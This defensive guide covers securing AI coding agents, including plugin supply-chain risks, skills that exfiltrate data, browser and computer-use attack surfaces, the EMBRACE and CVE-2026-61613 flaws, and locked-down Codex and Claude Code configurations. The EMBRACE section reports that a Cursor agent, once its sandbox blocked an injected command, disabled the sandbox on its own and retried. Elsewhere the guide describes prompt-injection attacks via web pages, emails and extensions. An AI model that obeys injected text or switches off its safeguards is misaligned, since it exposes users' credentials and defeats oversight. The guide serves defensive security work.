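Plugin parts that run automatically can also be useful. Anthropic offers a plugin that looks for security flaws in the code Claude writes. Once installed, it runs without a command, which makes it more dependable than a check the model has to start.

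### One approval for several capabilities

Claude Code's `enabledPlugins` setting records each enabled plugin by name and marketplace but does not list its parts. Pluto Security describes installation as a "single, opaque click of consent" that activates skills, servers, hooks and programs together. According to *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026), most developers consent without reading any of the source code.

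When a user approves a plugin, Claude Code also turns on any others that the plugin lists as required, even if their authors set them to start disabled. A plugin's server entry can also point to a remote service. If the user signs in to that service, the plugin has in effect added an app connector. Some plugins open a channel that brings messages from a service such as Telegram or Slack directly into the conversation, which may expose the agent to text from strangers.

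When a user enables a plugin, it can ask for an API token. Claude Code stores sensitive values in the macOS Keychain or a credentials file, but it passes every configured value to the plugin's hooks. A token entered for a database server is therefore also available to a formatting script that runs as a hook.

Claude Code loads a plugin from a project's `.claude/skills/` folder only after the user trusts the project folder. Each of the plugin's MCP servers needs separate approval, and its monitors do not load. A plugin in the user's personal skills folder has none of these restrictions and needs no installation step, so any program that can write to that folder can add a plugin to the user's next session.

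### What an update can change

An `enabledPlugins` entry still applies after the plugin is updated. Suppose version 1.0 of a plugin contains one skill, and version 1.1 adds a hook and a tool server. The entry that enabled the skill now also covers the hook and the server. An attacker who takes over the plugin author's release process could use this to reach everyone who installs or updates the plugin.

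A version number in the plugin's own files gives users little protection. Claude Code uses it to detect updates, so the plugin's author controls when users get new code. If a plugin from a Git repository has no version number, every new commit counts as an update.

Anthropic lets a marketplace pin each plugin it lists to an exact commit, which is the only way to freeze the plugin's files. A user who adds a marketplace can pin the catalog itself only to a branch or tag, which the marketplace's owner can move. The reliable approach for a company is to run its own marketplace and pin each plugin to a reviewed commit.

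Pinning a plugin to a commit does not fix the version of code that the plugin downloads later. One of Anthropic's examples launches a server with `npx @company/mcp-server`, which names a package without a version. As with postmark-mcp, a new release could change the server while the plugin's files stay the same. Reviewers should check launch commands and add any missing version numbers.

If a plugin updates during a session, its hooks and servers keep running from the old version until the user reloads plugins, and its monitors do so until the session restarts. This delays security fixes as well as malicious changes.

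Anthropic handles one type of plugin source more carefully. When a marketplace supplies a plugin by running a command on the user's machine, Claude Code shows the command and asks for confirmation. An administrator's script can approve the command by its hash, but the approval lapses if the command, the plugin or the catalog changes. Approving hooks and servers by hash in the same way would prevent an update from adding them silently, but it would also mean more prompts.

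### Limiting where plugins come from

The managed setting `strictKnownMarketplaces` lets administrators restrict Claude Code to a list of marketplaces. It can also block plugins that come from skills folders rather than a marketplace. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced a setting of the same name, in public preview, for its Copilot command-line tool and for Visual Studio Code.

Another setting, `blockedMarketplaces`, blocks particular sources before Claude Code downloads anything from them. It applies to updates as well as new installations, so a marketplace added before the rule existed can no longer supply plugins. Because the setting blocks only downloads, an administrator responding to a malicious plugin should also disable the copies already on developers' machines.

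Permitting a marketplace is much broader than permitting a plugin. A marketplace is a catalog, and Anthropic allows the entries to point to other Git repositories, npm packages or zip files. The marketplace's owner can add entries at any time. Companies can approve individual plugins instead. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, the plan's owners can choose which plugins members can see and use. Plugins distributed through those settings cannot include a top-level `bin/` directory, which removes one of the ways a plugin can add programs.

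### Separate limits on hooks and servers

A company may want a plugin's skills but not its hooks or servers. Claude Code has separate settings for several parts of a plugin. The table shows these settings as Anthropic described them in June 2026, except for the last row, which is from November.

| Setting | What it limits |
| :- | :- |
| `allowManagedHooksOnly` | Blocks hooks from users, projects and most plugins, but not from plugins that the company forces on |
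| `allowedHttpHookUrls` | Restricts the web addresses to which hooks can send data |
| `disableSkillShellExecution` | Stops the shell commands embedded in users', projects' and plugins' skills |
| `allowedChannelPlugins` | Restricts which plugins can push messages into a session |
| `managed-mcp.json` | Loads only the MCP servers that the company lists, with a few exceptions that administrators can allow |

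A plugin can contain hooks written as JavaScript functions. Anthropic calls such a plugin a mod, and a mod can rewrite or answer the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs* describes managed settings that let a company block user-installed mods or allow only its own.

Strict settings can also disable things that developers need. Atlan, a software company, has a Claude Code plugin that administrators can install for all their users. Atlan's standard template leaves out `allowManagedHooksOnly` because the setting also turns off unrelated customizations, which could include a developer's own script for blocking dangerous commands.

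The exclusive list in `managed-mcp.json` also covers the servers that plugins supply. Suppose `enterprise-plugin` includes a database server, but the company's file lists only a documentation server. Claude Code leaves out the database server but still loads the plugin's skills and hooks. If a skill includes instructions to query the database, the agent may still reach it through a shell command with saved credentials.

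An empty list in the file blocks all plugin servers, and allowing claude.ai connectors with `allowAllClaudeAiMcps` does not restore them.

Anthropic suggests packaging approved servers as plugins so that developers can find and install them, but `managed-mcp.json` would suppress those servers too. A company that distributes servers this way can instead use the server allowlist, which Claude Code also applies to plugins. It should also set `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` to true, because developers can otherwise widen the allowlist in their own settings.

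### Marketplace controls in Codex

Codex accepts marketplaces from GitHub, other Git addresses and local folders, according to OpenAI's *Build plugins*. The `--ref` option ties a marketplace to a Git reference. OpenAI's example uses `main`, which is usually the branch that receives a project's latest changes, so following the example would not keep the marketplace at a fixed version.

Under the rules that OpenAI described in May 2026, administrators could limit MCP servers to approved entries, and an empty list disabled every server. They could also stop all plugin hooks from running, without the exception that Claude Code makes for plugins the company forces on. The rules did not include a list of permitted marketplaces.

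Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Plugin Marketplace* (2026), from the same month, reports that administrators can prevent a plugin's installation by marking it as disabled in a marketplace they run. This helps with plugins the company already knows about, but unlike Claude Code's allowlist, it would not stop a developer from adding an unfamiliar marketplace. OpenAI may have added a source rule since May, so its current documentation is worth checking.

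### Skills that do more than the user asked

A published skill called "deep-work" shows why a plugin's description is a poor guide to its behaviour. The skill is supposed to record periods of concentrated work and draw a chart of them. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that it also instructs the agent to do things that charting the past week doesn't require. The agent must send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram, a messaging service, and collect and send details of the computer, its network settings and the user's command history.

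SkillScope is a tool for finding and restricting such actions. Wu and colleagues count an action as excessive if the user's request does not authorize it, or if the agent could complete the request without it. The same action can therefore be acceptable for one request and excessive for another. Uploading a report is fine when the user asks to share it, but not when the user asks for a local summary. SkillScope works in three stages:

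1. It combines the skill's written instructions and code into one graph of actions, then picks out actions that don't fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. It generates user requests from paths through the graph. For each request, it checks whether the request authorizes the suspect action, and runs the skill again without that action to see whether the task still succeeds.
3. It rewrites the skill so that an excessive action no longer runs by default and remains available only for requests that call for it.

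Wu and colleagues first tested detection on 200 skills they had labelled by hand, half of them with excessive actions. SkillScope's F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 94.53%. That corresponds to detecting 95 of the 100 skills with excessive actions and wrongly flagging six of the other 100.

SkillScope found suspect actions in 8,328 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive ones in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total. That share is uncertain because even a low rate of false alarms adds up over so many skills. If SkillScope wrongly flagged 6% of harmless skills, as it did in the smaller test, about 3,900 of the 6,590 would be false alarms. At 2%, about 1,250 would be. The smaller test found six errors among 100 harmless skills, which is too few to tell which rate is closer.

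Not all of the 6,590 skills are malicious. A careless developer can write an instruction that is too broad, and an unnecessary action may do no harm. The result is better evidence that skills often do more than their tasks require than that attackers wrote them.

Rewriting the skills reduced the excessive actions that ran during test tasks by 88.56%, and every legitimate task in that test still succeeded. About one in nine of the excessive actions still ran, so SkillScope cannot replace a sandbox or limits on outgoing connections. It also covers only behaviour that appears in the skill's files or during a test run. For example, Wu and colleagues exclude attacks through an unknown flaw in a package the skill uses.

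### What review can and cannot catch

A reviewer who read the deep-work skill would probably have noticed the instruction to send command history to Telegram. Other problems are harder to see. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* warns that a marketplace skill for managing dependencies could take over the agent's choice of packages. Installing a package is normal in a coding task, so a reviewer has to check which package the skill recommends and who publishes it.

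Users can't tell from a marketplace's name how carefully anyone has reviewed its plugins. Claude Code reserves Anthropic's official and community marketplace names for catalogs in Anthropic's own GitHub repositories, which makes those catalogs harder to impersonate. Even so, Anthropic warns that a plugin from any marketplace can run code with the user's privileges. Kapner describes an ecosystem with no central vetting, no code signing and no sandbox for running plugins. Code signing would help users confirm who published a plugin, but not whether it is safe.

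Central review is still worthwhile for a company because one careful reading can protect every developer who installs the same version. The reviewer should look at hooks, monitors, launch commands and required plugins as well as the skill text, and compare the files again before approving an update. The error-log monitor described earlier could pass such a review because its code only reads a file, but it could still deliver a stranger's text to the model.

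## What changes when the agent can use a browser or the desktop?

Tool servers, app connectors and most plugins give an agent named operations, such as reading an issue or sending an email. Browser use and computer use let the agent work with a screen, mouse and keyboard instead. It can then do much of what its user could do by hand, but the harness has far less information to check each action.

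### From screenshot to click

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes the cycle for developers who build their own agents on Claude. In one example, the user asks for a picture of a cat, saved to the desktop:

1. The harness sends the model the request and a set of 17 tools, with names such as `screenshot`, `left_click` and `type`.
2. The model requests a screenshot. The harness captures the screen and returns the image.
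3. The model decides to open the web browser, finds it in the image, and requests a left click at a pair of coordinates, 512 across and 742 down.
4. The harness clicks at that point and returns a new screenshot, which shows the model what happened.
5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting another action.

The model can also request several actions in one reply, such as clicking near the top of the screen, typing "pictures of cats" and taking a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops if one fails, because each action usually depends on the one before. A batch can fill in a form and submit it before anyone sees the result, so Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action, not once per reply.

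### Why a rule can't judge a click

An agent that comments on an issue through a tool server makes a call that specifies the tool, the repository, the issue and the text of the comment. A rule can check each of these against a list and refuse a comment in the wrong repository.

When the agent works through the screen, the same step is a left click at coordinates such as (640, 60). Those coordinates could fall on a "Comment" button on one page and a "Delete" button on the next. To evaluate the click, the harness would have to check what was under the pointer at that moment, because the page may have changed since the last screenshot.

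Christodorescu and colleagues consider it pointless to write security policies for clicks and keystrokes, so ceLLMate, their sandbox for browser agents, checks web requests instead. The browser has to send a request before anything changes on the website, however the agent operates the page, and the request identifies the action much more clearly than the click does. A rule could then, for example, allow the agent to comment on issue 745 and do nothing else.

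The method needs each website's developers to explain what its web requests mean, and it does not solve the problem, described earlier, of turning a user's request into rules. It also would not help when a desktop application changes local files, because that involves no web request.

OpenAI supports site tools, which are actions that a web page provides for ChatGPT to use in the desktop app's built-in browser. With a site tool, the agent could once again make a named call that a rule can check. But the website supplies the tool, so an untrusted site poses the same problem as an untrusted tool server.

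### Whose authority a click carries

When an agent clicks in an application or web page, the application or page acts with the access it already has, as if the user had clicked. If the user has signed in to a cloud provider's console, an agent's click on "Delete" there deletes a server with the user's permissions.

A browser can therefore let the agent bypass restrictions set elsewhere. For example, a developer might limit the agent's GitHub token to reading one repository, as recommended in the earlier example of the Pacman project. If the agent can also use a browser in which the developer is signed in to GitHub, it can open, edit and merge code in every repository where the developer can, because the token's limits apply only to requests made with the token.

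The agent also weakens the same-origin policy, a protection that browsers have had since 1995. The policy keeps websites from interacting with each other, according to the University of Washington's account of its research on AI browsers. For example, an unsafe site open in one tab can't read a bank's page open in another.

But the policy limits websites' code, not the user, and an agent acts in the user's place, so it can read instructions in one tab and follow them in another. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports attacks of this kind on several agent-driven browsers, with effects ranging from false information to data leaking between sites. The attacks resemble two old types that web developers spent years building defences against. In cross-site scripting, an attacker's code runs inside a trusted site's page, and in cross-site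 request forgery, one site makes the browser send unwanted requests to another.

### Four features, four switches

"Browser access" can mean several things, and OpenAI lets administrators turn off four of them separately in Codex. The table is based on OpenAI's description from November 2026.

| Feature | Who operates it | Where the clicks go |
| :- | :- | :- |
| In-app browser pane | The user | Web pages inside the Codex desktop app |
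| Browser Use in the in-app browser | The agent | The same pages |
| Browser Use through the Chrome extension | The agent | The user's own Chrome, with its signed-in accounts |
| Computer Use | The agent | Desktop applications on macOS and Windows |

The agent usually has more authority in the user's everyday browser than in the in-app browser, because people sign in to many services in their everyday browser. That difference disappears if the user imports cookies and passwords from Chrome into the in-app browser. A cookie can keep a user signed in to a site, so importing it may transfer the session. Administrators can block such imports.

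If an administrator turns off the Chrome extension but leaves Computer Use on, Codex might still be able to operate Chrome as an ordinary desktop application. A rule that blocks Chrome in Computer Use would prevent this.

An extension also shares the browser with every other extension the user has installed. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that a single malicious extension could take over the AI features of five products based on Chromium, the open-source core of Chrome. In some demonstrations, the attack could reach files, sensors and browser data.

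Access to the browser can also give control over an agent on the desktop. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to Claude's desktop app. Any browser extension that could control the claude.ai website could use Dispatch to run code on the user's computer, or on another computer signed in to the same Claude account. A malicious extension on an employee's home computer could therefore run code on their work laptop.

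Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that the risk remains in other features that let a website direct an agent on the user's machine, such as Claude Code's Remote Control. Remote Control is designed to work this way, although Weizman's employer, Forever Security, sells security software for company computers and so benefits from the concern.

### OpenAI's rules for websites

Administrators can set a default for all websites and add exceptions for particular ones. Each rule covers four permissions: access to the site, uploads, downloads, and use of the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP). CDP is the interface debugging tools use to inspect and control a browser, and it gives the agent much deeper access to a page than clicking does.

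A company that uses Codex only to test its own website might choose these settings:

| Rule | Site access | Uploads | Downloads | CDP |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Default | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| `https://staging.example.com` | Allow | Default | Allow | Default |

"Default" in the second row means the site uses the value from the first row. The agent can therefore open the test site and download files from it, but cannot upload files or use CDP there. If two site rules match the same address, OpenAI applies the stricter value for each permission.

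A rule identifies a site by its origin (protocol, host and port). It cannot single out a page, so a rule for `https://github.com` covers every repository on GitHub, as a hostname allowlist does. The upload setting applies only to files, so an agent could still type a secret into a form on any site it can open.

Access to browsing history has a separate control. A developer's history can reveal the names of unannounced projects and the addresses of internal systems, and an agent rarely needs this information to test a web page.

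Even if a policy allows a site, Codex can still ask for the user's approval before using it. An approval can last for one turn (the agent's work on a single message) or for the whole conversation. An automatic reviewer can handle some approval requests unless an administrator turns it off. Users may be able to save an "Always allow" approval for one site, or for a capability across every site. An approval for uploads on every site is much broader than most tasks require, and administrators can prevent users from saving one.

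OpenAI processes policies from top to bottom, and a policy marked "Stops after match" makes Codex skip everything below it, including the restrictions the company set for the whole workspace. A policy meant to give one team access to an extra website could therefore remove unrelated limits. Administrators can preview the combined result for a particular user before saving.

### How a rule identifies an application

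Computer Use has a similar default for applications, with exceptions for individual ones. A rule on macOS uses the application's bundle identifier, a fixed name that its developer assigns. Windows applications installed as packages have an equivalent identifier.

For other Windows programs, OpenAI requires the verified publisher and product details from the program's digital signature, not just a filename, because anyone can rename a file. A company that wants to permit its design tool on both systems needs a rule for each.

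On macOS, administrators can prevent users from enabling locked computer use, but this doesn't affect users who have already enabled it.

### Claude Code's approvals

Claude Code asks the user for access to applications in each session. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes computer use as a research preview for macOS that is off by default and available only on two individual plans. The user turns it on for a project and grants two macOS permissions, one for clicking and typing and one for seeing the screen, but neither step gives the agent access to every application.

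When the agent first needs an application, a prompt in the terminal names it and lists any extra access requested, such as the clipboard. The user can refuse or allow it until the session ends. Some applications also have a warning:

- Terminals and code editors: "Equivalent to shell access".
- Finder, the macOS file manager: it can read or write any file.
- System Settings: it can change the system's settings.

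When the user approves an application, the agent's level of control depends on the type of application. The agent can only view browsers and trading platforms, and it can only click in terminals and code editors. It gets full control of all other applications.

View-only access prevents an unwanted trade or purchase, but it doesn't prevent a leak. The model can read anything shown in an approved browser window, including private messages and an attacker's instructions, and it may have another way to send data out. The tiers also depend on the type of application, regardless of what the user has open in it. A mail program would presumably fall into the last group, with full control and no special warning, although a sent message can be harder to reverse than an edited file.

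Anthropic's Claude Code includes several protections that need no setup. While the agent works, it hides applications the user hasn't approved, so a chat message that arrives in one of them should not reach the model. Screenshots leave out the terminal where the session runs. The user can press Escape at any time to stop the agent, and Claude Code intercepts that key press so injected instructions can't use it to dismiss a dialog.

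Claude's desktop app also has a configurable list of applications that the agent may never use. The terminal version doesn't have such a list yet, so a user who wants to keep the agent out of an application has to refuse the prompt in each session.

### Why a terminal amounts to a shell

If an agent could type in a terminal window, it could bypass restrictions on its shell tool. Suppose a developer has turned on the shell sandbox and added a rule that blocks `git push`. The agent could enter the same command in the terminal, and the rule would not match because the harness would receive keystrokes instead of a shell call. The command would also run outside the sandbox, under the user's account, because the sandbox does not cover desktop programs.

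Codex refuses to operate terminals through the desktop for this reason. Claude Code's click-only tier is a compromise that lets the agent select a tab or press a button but not type a command. The warning still makes sense, particularly for code editors. An editor's "Run" button starts the project's code, which the agent may have written, so a developer who approves the editor also lets the agent run that code.

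The agent can run commands more safely through the shell tool than in a terminal window, because permission rules and the sandbox both apply to the shell tool.

### EMBRACE: five browsers with too much access

On 29 October 2026, Forever Security published flaws in the browsers built into five developer tools: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Visual Studio Code (VS Code) and Claude Desktop. It named the pattern EMBRACE. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) lists three rules that an ordinary browser enforces: a page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows. Vendors had loosened restrictions in their built-in browsers so that the AI could preview projects and read tabs, and one of the rules failed in each product.

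The table shows the position as of 30 October 2026, according to Cornelißen's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) and Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026). Later releases may differ.

| Tool | Cause | Effect | Status |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Codex | Local pages had no limit on which files they could read | A local page could read any of the user's files and send them out | Reported 27 July. Not fixed, though OpenAI told The Register it was working on a solution |
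| VS Code | The limit to the project folder covered the page but not its background scripts | The same | Reported 10 September. Microsoft declined the report, and the flaw remained open |
| Claude Desktop | The same as VS Code | The same | Reported 23 July. Anthropic declined it, then accepted a matching report from another company. No confirmed fix |
| Cursor | Any web page could put content into the agent's chat box | A page could get the agent to run code after the user pressed Enter once | Reported 10 September. Fixed 1 October, with no version number given |
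| GitHub Copilot | The app believed the address that a page reported for itself | A fake sign-in page could show GitHub's address | Fixed in version 1.1.29, on 13 October |

In the file-reading attack, a developer downloads a project that looks like a financial report and asks the assistant to set it up. The assistant follows the project's instructions and offers a link to a local page, which the developer clicks. On Forever Security's own machine, that one click exposed SSH keys, access tokens and files of passwords.

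The developer, not the agent, makes that click. A company that had turned off only Browser Use in Codex would probably still have been exposed, because the browser pane would have stayed on. The site rules described above control what the agent does in the browser, so they may not have helped either. Turning off the pane would have removed the route.

Anthropic and Microsoft both pointed in their defence to Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks whether the developer trusts a project folder. This defence has some merit, because a trusted project can often run code in other ways, such as through an installation script. But Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Zorz that coding tools are unusable without that trust, so everyone grants it, and the prompt "provides zero protection to the user". The vendors' defence is also weakened by the fact that VS Code and Claude Desktop tried to confine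 local pages to the project folder, which suggests that trusting a project was never meant to expose the rest of the disk.

The Cursor flaw shows how a model can weaken a separate protection. The web page displayed a harmless-looking button with a hidden command for the agent. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. According to Cornelißen, the researchers found that the attack's success depended on which model the agent used. Cursor has not replied to them.

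Cornelißen notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so the report is partly advertising, but finds the technical account well documented. GitHub, Cursor and Anthropic each fixed or accepted at least one problem of the kind described, which makes the findings more credible. Users of Cursor and Copilot should update. Users of the other three can open unfamiliar local pages in an ordinary browser, which restricts what the pages can do much more than the built-in browser does, and avoid typing passwords into the built-in browser.

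### CVE-2026-61613: a web page inside the container

An earlier flaw in Cursor affected its Cloud Agent, which works in a container on remote machines. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-61613 Detail* (2026), part of the agent's software in the container accepted connections without checking who made them. When a session had a browser, an attacker's web page could connect to that software and run code in the session.

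The code could then reach the session's files, repository contents, environment variables and credentials, including GitHub access tokens. Cursor fixed the flaw on 31 March 2026 by requiring authentication, and the public record of the flaw appeared on 15 July. Because the fix was to Cursor's own service, users probably had nothing to install.

A filter on outgoing connections would not have stopped the page from reaching the agent's software, because both were inside the same container. The container kept the attacker off the developer's own computer, but a stolen GitHub token works from anywhere, so the damage could have spread to any repository the token covered. The published severity score of 7.7 out of 10 is based on a high impact on the session and a low impact on other systems. The rating for other systems seems too low for a token with broad permissions.

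### How often does prompt injection succeed?

EMBRACE and the Cloud Agent flaw were software faults that vendors can correct. Prompt injection is harder to eliminate, because a browser agent has to read pages that strangers wrote. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will sometimes follow commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

At the 2026 Black Hat USA security conference, researchers from Zenity Labs took over five browser agents: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. According to Notebookcheck, the attacks required only an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post, and the victim did not have to click anything. Zenity had first demonstrated the method on Comet in March.

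Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, reports on a test of seven popular AI browsers in which attacks could trick the agents in four of them into handing over personal data.

"Five out of five" means that the researchers found at least one attack that worked on each agent. An ordinary hostile page might still succeed only rarely. The three browsers that withstood the other test may also have weaknesses that its attacks didn't exploit. The counts don't separate the model's resistance from the protections around it, so we can't tell from them whether a newer model in the same product would do better.

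As described earlier, when Shavit tried recorded attacks on a current agent that used named tools, none succeeded. This doesn't contradict the higher rate found here, because recorded attacks are easier to resist than ones that researchers tailor to a product, and that agent wasn't reading live web pages.

Even a low attack success rate can matter for an agent that browses a lot. If each hostile page had an independent 1% chance of success, an agent that visited 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of following the attacker's instructions on at least one. An attacker can publish many such pages at little cost.

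The possible damage depends on which accounts the agent can reach. In the abstract for a conference talk, Bargury lists full takeovers of Slack, X, 1Password and Claude accounts, silent theft from Gmail and Google Drive, and code running on the victim's computer. The abstract describes what the speaker plans to show, so it's weak evidence of how reliable the attacks are. The list is still useful for deciding which accounts to keep out of an agent's browser. A password manager such as 1Password is the most important to keep out, since it can open all the others.

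Vendors add their own defences. For agents built with its computer-use tools, Anthropic runs classifiers on what the tools return, including screenshots. If a classifier suspects an injection, it prompts the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic still recommends that developers run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine with minimal privileges, keep sensitive data such as login details away from it, limit it to an allowlist of websites, and require human confirmation for actions with real consequences.

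### When to use the screen, and when not to

Some work can only be done through a graphical interface. An agent can compile a macOS menu bar application with shell commands, but it has to use the application to check whether a slider updates its label. It also needs a graphical interface to see whether a dialog is cut off at the bottom in a small window, to use a phone simulator, or to operate a hardware control panel that has no command-line version.

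Anthropic treats computer use as a last resort because screen control is the broadest and slowest method. Before controlling the desktop, Claude tries an MCP server for the service, then a shell command, then its Chrome extension for browser work. This order also makes sense for security, although MCP servers and shell commands still need their own limits.

For a website, a scripted browser test is often enough. Playwright, a widely used testing program, follows written steps such as opening a page, pressing the "Sign up" button and checking for a welcome message. The agent can write the script and read the results without operating a browser itself. A reviewer can read the steps beforehand, and the script repeats them without a model choosing what to do next. Hostile text on a page therefore can't redirect the test while it runs, though it could still reach the model through the results.

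A script checks only what its author thought to include. It may confirm that a button exists but miss that another element covers half of it. An agent that can see the page is better at noticing such problems, but it doesn't need the developer's own browser for this.

Warp's *Computer Use for agents* describes one way to keep an agent's computer use separate from the user's desktop. Warp, which makes a terminal with built-in agents, offers computer use only in isolated cloud environments, not in sessions on the user's machine. Each environment includes a Chromium browser, which the agent can operate visually or with Playwright commands. The agent can record a video of a test for a person to review. Neither the environment nor the video includes the user's desktop or credentials.

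Isolation like this greatly reduces the damage a mistake can do, as long as nobody puts the credentials back into the isolated environment. Warp advises users not to give these agents API keys or personal information, and to restrict internet access to known sites where possible. A test account with invented data is usually enough to check a sign-up page.

An isolated desktop doesn't suit every native application. Anthropic's sample environment runs Linux, so it can't test a macOS menu bar. A macOS virtual machine or a spare Mac with no personal accounts would work for many such tests. If the developer's own desktop is the only option, the developer can close any private documents in the application under test, then approve only that application, which leaves the agent with little else to see or click.

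## How are unneeded features switched off and kept off?

One setting is usually enough to turn a feature off. Keeping it off is harder because a user, a project or the agent itself may be able to turn it back on, and some controls leave the feature available when they fail. A dependable approach is to list what the task needs, use a settings file that the developer's account can't edit to turn off everything else, and test the result.

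### Listing what the task needs

Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix a failing test in a repository whose tests run offline. The packages are already installed, and the tests use sample data stored in the repository. For each capability, the developer considers whether the task would fail without it.

| Capability | Needed? | What might justify an exception |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Reading and editing the repository | Yes | |
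| Shell commands | Yes, to run the tests | |
| Network access for commands | No | The repair needs a new package |
| Web search | No | Neither the developer nor the model recognizes an error message |
| MCP servers | No | Some documentation is available only through a server |
| App connectors | No | The bug report is in an issue tracker and is too long to paste |
| Plugins | No | The team's review checklist comes as a plugin |
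| Browser use | No | The fault turns out to be in a page's layout |
| Computer use | No | None likely |

A company can base its inventory partly on usage records. Claude Code can export records of its activity, and Anthropic says that setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` adds the names of the MCP servers and tools that agents call. A server that nobody has used for a month is easy to remove. The records are less helpful for deciding whether the other servers are needed, since an agent may call a server when a file in the repository would have worked just as well.

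Each exception should cover one task and have an end date. A developer who needs a new package should get access to one package source for one installation, not to the whole internet for the rest of the project.

### Defaults and requirements

In June 2026, OpenAI described how Codex keeps defaults and requirements in separate files. Users can change the defaults in `managed_config.toml` during a session, but Codex restores them the next time it starts. Users can't relax the requirements in `requirements.toml`. If a user's setting conflicts with one, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user.

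A managed default works well for short exceptions. If commands are offline by default, a developer can turn the network on for one installation, and it will be off again at the next start. However, the developer can turn it back on after every start, so requirements are better for features that no task should use.

A single file can also contain both defaults and locks. In GitHub Copilot, `permissions.defaultMode` only sets the mode in which a new session starts, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, so users can still switch modes if an administrator sets it to "manual". To stop users from turning approvals off altogether, the administrator has to set `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode`.

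Claude Code ranks settings in this order, from highest priority to lowest: managed settings, command-line arguments, the developer's local settings for the project, the project's shared settings, and the developer's personal settings. A developer can therefore usually override a restriction in the project's shared file locally. Deny rules are an exception, because permission rules from different files combine and a deny rule overrides an allow rule.

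Someone who works alone can create the same system files if they have administrator rights on their machine. The agent can't change those files as long as it runs without those rights.

### A Codex configuration for offline tests

This example uses the settings OpenAI documented in June 2026, plus an entry for app connectors that Codex's code also accepts. The paths are for macOS and Linux.

```toml
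# /etc/codex/requirements.toml: limits that users can't change

allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]  # no full access
allowed_web_search_modes = []     # leaves only "disabled"
allow_managed_hooks_only = true   # skips user, project and plugin hooks

[features]
in_app_browser = false            # the browser pane
browser_use = false               # the agent's use of a browser
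computer_use = false              # the agent's use of desktop apps

[mcp_servers]                     # present but empty: no servers

[apps.example_app]                # one entry for each connected app
enabled = false

[experimental_network]            # matters only if a user turns
enabled = true                    # the network on
managed_allowed_domains_only = true
allowed_domains = ["packages.example.com"]
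```

```toml
# /etc/codex/managed_config.toml: starting values that users can change

sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"

[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = false
```

The empty `[mcp_servers]` heading makes Codex disable every MCP server. If the heading were missing, Codex would place no limit on them. The three entries under `[features]` are feature pins, which fix a feature as on or off. Codex rejects a user's attempt to change a pinned feature, but any feature the file doesn't mention remains available. The browser pane needs its own pin because the file-reading flaw described earlier worked through the pane, not through the agent's own browsing.

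The second file makes commands start offline. It sets `network_access` to false, which OpenAI notes is already the default in this sandbox mode, but including the setting makes Codex restore that value at every start. If a developer turns the network on, the `[experimental_network]` section limits commands to one host, which here serves the company's own copy of the packages it uses. That section can't turn the network on by itself. Codex may still ask the developer to approve a command that needs more access than the sandbox gives, so the developer has to refuse those requests too.

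The file disables connectors and plugins less completely. Each `[apps]` entry turns off one app, so an app connected later would need a new entry. Turning apps off in the ChatGPT workspace is more thorough. For plugins, the file disables hooks and servers, but the model can still use their skills. Any scripts the agent runs for those skills would run in the same sandbox as its other commands.

### A Claude Code configuration for offline tests

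Claude Code needs two files, which belong in `/etc/claude-code/` on Linux or `/Library/Application Support/ClaudeCode/` on macOS. The first, `managed-mcp.json`, contains an empty list of servers:

```json
{ "mcpServers": {} }
```

The second is `managed-settings.json`:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "WebSearch",
      "WebFetch",
      "Edit(/.claude/**)",
      "Edit(~/.claude/settings.json)",
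      "Edit(~/.claude/skills/**)"
    ]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": [],
      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true
    }
  },
  "disableClaudeAiConnectors": true,
  "strictKnownMarketplaces": [],
  "allowManagedHooksOnly": true,
  "disableSkillShellExecution": true,
  "disableRemoteControl": true
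}
```

JSON files can't contain comments, so the table explains the main entries. It draws on Anthropic's documentation from May to November 2026.

| Entry | What it turns off | What it leaves |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Empty `managed-mcp.json` | Servers from users, projects and plugins, and Claude in Chrome in terminal sessions | Servers that the company provides through `managedMcpServers` |
| `WebSearch` and `WebFetch` | The built-in web tools | Commands that use the network |
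| `network` | Connections from sandboxed commands, without asking the user | The harness's own connections |
| `allowUnsandboxedCommands` | Retries outside the sandbox | Commands listed in `excludedCommands` |
| `disableClaudeAiConnectors` | Connectors that Claude Code fetches from claude.ai | Connectors that the desktop app delivers |
| `strictKnownMarketplaces` | Every plugin marketplace | Plugins that users have already installed |
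| `allowManagedHooksOnly` | Hooks from users, projects and most plugins | Hooks from plugins that the company forces on |
| `disableRemoteControl` | Control of the session from another device | |

The ban on unsandboxed commands doesn't cover those listed in `excludedCommands`, so administrators should check that nobody has added entries there for convenience.

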